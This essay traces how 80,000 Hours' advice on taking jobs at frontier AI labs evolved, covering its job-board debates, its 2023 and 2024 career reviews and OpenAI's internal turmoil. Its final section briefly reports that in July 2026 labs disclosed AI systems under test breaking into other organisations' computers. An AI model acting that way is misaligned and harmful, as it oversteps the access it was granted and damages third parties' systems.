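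The head of the job board at the time replied that it was not feasible to say how much each job was listed for career capital and how much for direct impact. A colleague explained that every job offered some of both. This is true but does not answer the objection, because 80,000 Hours could have said which jobs it would not have listed for their direct impact alone, without scoring anything.

Other readers wanted the mixed list to stay. One worked at the Confederation of British Industry, a business lobby. A colleague had recently left to run the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a British government body that advises on AI. The reader doubted that the colleague's previous job had done much direct good, so a board restricted to high-impact jobs would have left it out. The move is a good example of career capital helping someone later, though a job at a business lobby does not make AI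 systems more powerful while the person builds that capital.

80,000 Hours promised to mark the organisations it most recommended, link each employer to discussion of it on the EA Forum and rewrite the line at the top. By September 2023 the developer considered the complaint mostly resolved. But marking employers was a doubtful remedy for labs. Becker had noted in 2022 that 80,000 Hours listed OpenAI as a recommended organisation, so a mark beside OpenAI's name could make an IT support job there look better than it was.

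### The June 2023 review

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published its first career review devoted to working at a leading AI lab. The group rated this path "it's complicated", compared with "Recommended" for safety research. It based the review on the October 2022 survey, a second survey and its own medium-depth investigation. It thought some readers would do more good at a lab than anywhere else, while others would do serious harm there.

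It concluded that broadly advancing AI capabilities was "probably harmful", mainly because faster progress leaves less time for safety work. The group weighed this against four arguments for going faster:

- Researchers have a poor record of predicting which kinds of capabilities work will later help safety.
- If cautious labs move quickly, less cautious ones may find it harder to enter the field.
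- Some work makes existing models more useful without making them more dangerous, and people could use those models to reduce the risk.
- Computing power may keep growing even if research slows, so that progress is more sudden when it resumes.

80,000 Hours guessed that losing time mattered more than all of these, but did not try to quantify them. The second argument looks weakest, because the release of GPT-3 seems to have encouraged rivals instead of keeping them out.

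#### Which jobs to refuse

The group exempted many jobs outside safety, especially junior ones. Someone just starting out would probably have little effect in either direction, so their learning mattered more than their output. This advice had hardly changed since Olsson and Ziegler discussed it on the podcast in 2018.

80,000 Hours added exceptions to its advice. It told readers to avoid research that makes very large models cheaper to train, as well as work in marketing, commercialisation and fundraising, unless they felt "awesome about the lab being a force for good".

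Both warnings closely follow the anonymous survey, in which Expert 6 had warned against efficiency research and Expert 1 against jobs that raise money or hype. But 80,000 Hours changed the condition for an exception. Expert 6 allowed one if the project clearly helped alignment or the team would handle it with great care, while 80,000 Hours based its exception on the employer. An engineer who admires Anthropic and wants to make its training runs cheaper could meet 80,000 Hours' condition but not Expert 6's.

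The employer test is also harder for an outsider to apply. One commenter, thinking of an engineer considering capabilities work, asked 80,000 Hours to be more opinionated about which lab to choose, since so much now depended on that choice. Hilton agreed that a confident answer, or even a confident list of things to consider, would be useful, but he had neither.

Another commenter thought the review was becoming like an article on whether to work for an oil company, "including in non-renewables roles". Hilton replied that labs were different because it was fairly unclear whether advances in capabilities were good or bad overall. The review had called them probably harmful. The two statements are compatible if "probably" meant a weak guess, but a reader deciding whether to accept a job would want to know how weak the guess was.

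#### Who should stay away

80,000 Hours also said people should probably not work at a lab if they could not follow strict security rules, were unusually sensitive to incentives and social pressure, or were not prepared to leave. It suggested that people in any career save enough to live on for 6 to 12 months. This is sensible, but it is hard to reconcile with the group's view that junior jobs were the least likely to do harm, because junior staff are the least likely to have that much saved.

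For those who did join, 80,000 Hours repeated several of the experts' precautions, such as keeping in touch with people who worried about the risks. It also said that a good employee could become part of the lab's "conscience" and, if they saw something really harmful, could organise an internal complaint, become a whistleblower or resign. Within a year, several senior safety staff at OpenAI had resigned.

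### From "some jobs" to "most jobs"

Early in 2024, Hilton still defended listing lab jobs on the board, writing that for some readers a lab could be the best next step "even in non-safety roles". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, attacked this position on the 80,000 Hours podcast that year. He did not object to people joining a lab to do safety work if they had checked that the work was real and would not end up as capabilities work. But he called it "indefensible and insane" to build dangerous systems at OpenAI or DeepMind to gain career capital or influence, when people could learn about AI in plenty of other places.

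Mowshowitz thought that only hundreds of people, or perhaps the low thousands, were directly advancing the most dangerous capabilities. If the number was 1,000, a typical new recruit would add 0.1% to the effort, six times the share Expert 8 had estimated from conference attendance. His point about learning elsewhere is stronger, because career capital cannot justify taking a harmful job if a harmless one teaches the same skills.

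80,000 Hours decided in May 2024 to revise its review because it had grown more worried about the labs over the past year. The new version, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), came out that August and described what had happened at OpenAI. In autumn 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Sam Altman for allegedly being dishonest, and he returned after employees threatened to leave. In spring 2024 senior members of the superalignment team, which worked on controlling much more capable systems, resigned. OpenAI had reportedly not given the team the 20% of its computing power that it had publicly promised, and it then closed the team.

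Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial pressure to make departing staff sign agreements not to criticise it or reveal that the agreements existed. This weakened the evidence behind earlier career advice, because former employees are among the few people who can tell advisers what a lab is like from the inside.

The overall verdict was still "it's complicated", but the warning now covered many more jobs.

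| Kind of job | June 2023 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety research, governance, information security | Main effect could be to reduce risk | Some are probably among the highest-impact jobs anywhere |
| Making training of large models more efficient | Avoid without strong trust in the lab | Avoid without strong trust in the lab |
| Marketing and fundraising | Avoid without strong trust in the lab | Avoid without strong trust in the lab |
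| Product, design, sales, HR and general operations | No specific warning, except for commercialisation | Avoid without strong trust in the lab |

80,000 Hours now thought that the main effect of "the vast majority of jobs" at these companies was to help the company succeed and to speed up AI. It thought that jobs building larger models probably sped up AI the most, and that jobs adapting finished models or building applications did so less, although good products also attract investment.

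80,000 Hours had also lost confidence in some of its older arguments. It now called the replaceability argument fairly weak, because a job offer suggests that the applicant would do the work better than the runner-up, which is bad if the work is harmful. It said the hope of influencing a lab "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to join. The group still considered labs among the best places to build career capital for AI safety, but it was wary of people taking somewhat harmful jobs to build it. It recommended trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere, for instance at a government institute or a nonprofit that tests AI models.

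#### The call to remove OpenAI from the board

A month before the revision came out, a forum member asked 80,000 Hours to stop advertising OpenAI jobs altogether. The member accepted that a few people might do good there, but thought they would need an unusual understanding of both AI safety and the company's internal politics, which a public job board could not select for. Another participant added that OpenAI was the most famous AI company, so anyone who learned of its vacancies only through the board was unlikely to be one of those few.

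The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. Since the spring, he had listed only its jobs in information security and direct safety work, a small share of its vacancies. He defended listing the security jobs by arguing that even a reckless company's models should not leak to its competitors. That argument is sound because it does not depend on trusting OpenAI.

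The safety jobs do require some capabilities work. The critic guessed that one job advertised as alignment research was 60% likely to be mostly capabilities work. The head of the job board relied more on the team's stated purpose, and said he would reconsider if a team published no relevant safety research within about a year. By then, anyone who had joined because of the listing would have spent that year there. He kept the jobs on the board but rewrote the notes beside them, which already linked to the review.

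#### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours still endorsed "the role, not the organisation" on its job board in June 2026. It advised people to join a harmful organisation only if the job did not directly cause much harm and was significantly better than their other options. For familiar employers and types of job, its staff normally looked at each vacancy for less than a minute. That is long enough to recognise a security job, but not to find out whether a research project will make training cheaper or who will see the results, so applicants have to check these things themselves.

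That rule predates July 2026, when labs disclosed that AI systems under test had broken into other organisations' computers, so it doesn't show how 80,000 Hours responded to those incidents. As of 2 September, the group's review of lab jobs mentioned neither the break-ins nor the pauses in training that followed. The group had made a few small updates to the review in 2025, but it still described the leading companies as they stood in summer 2024. The group had warned in the review that it might become outdated quickly. A reader deciding that September whether they trusted a lab enough to work in its product team would have found two-year-old evidence about the lab's conduct.
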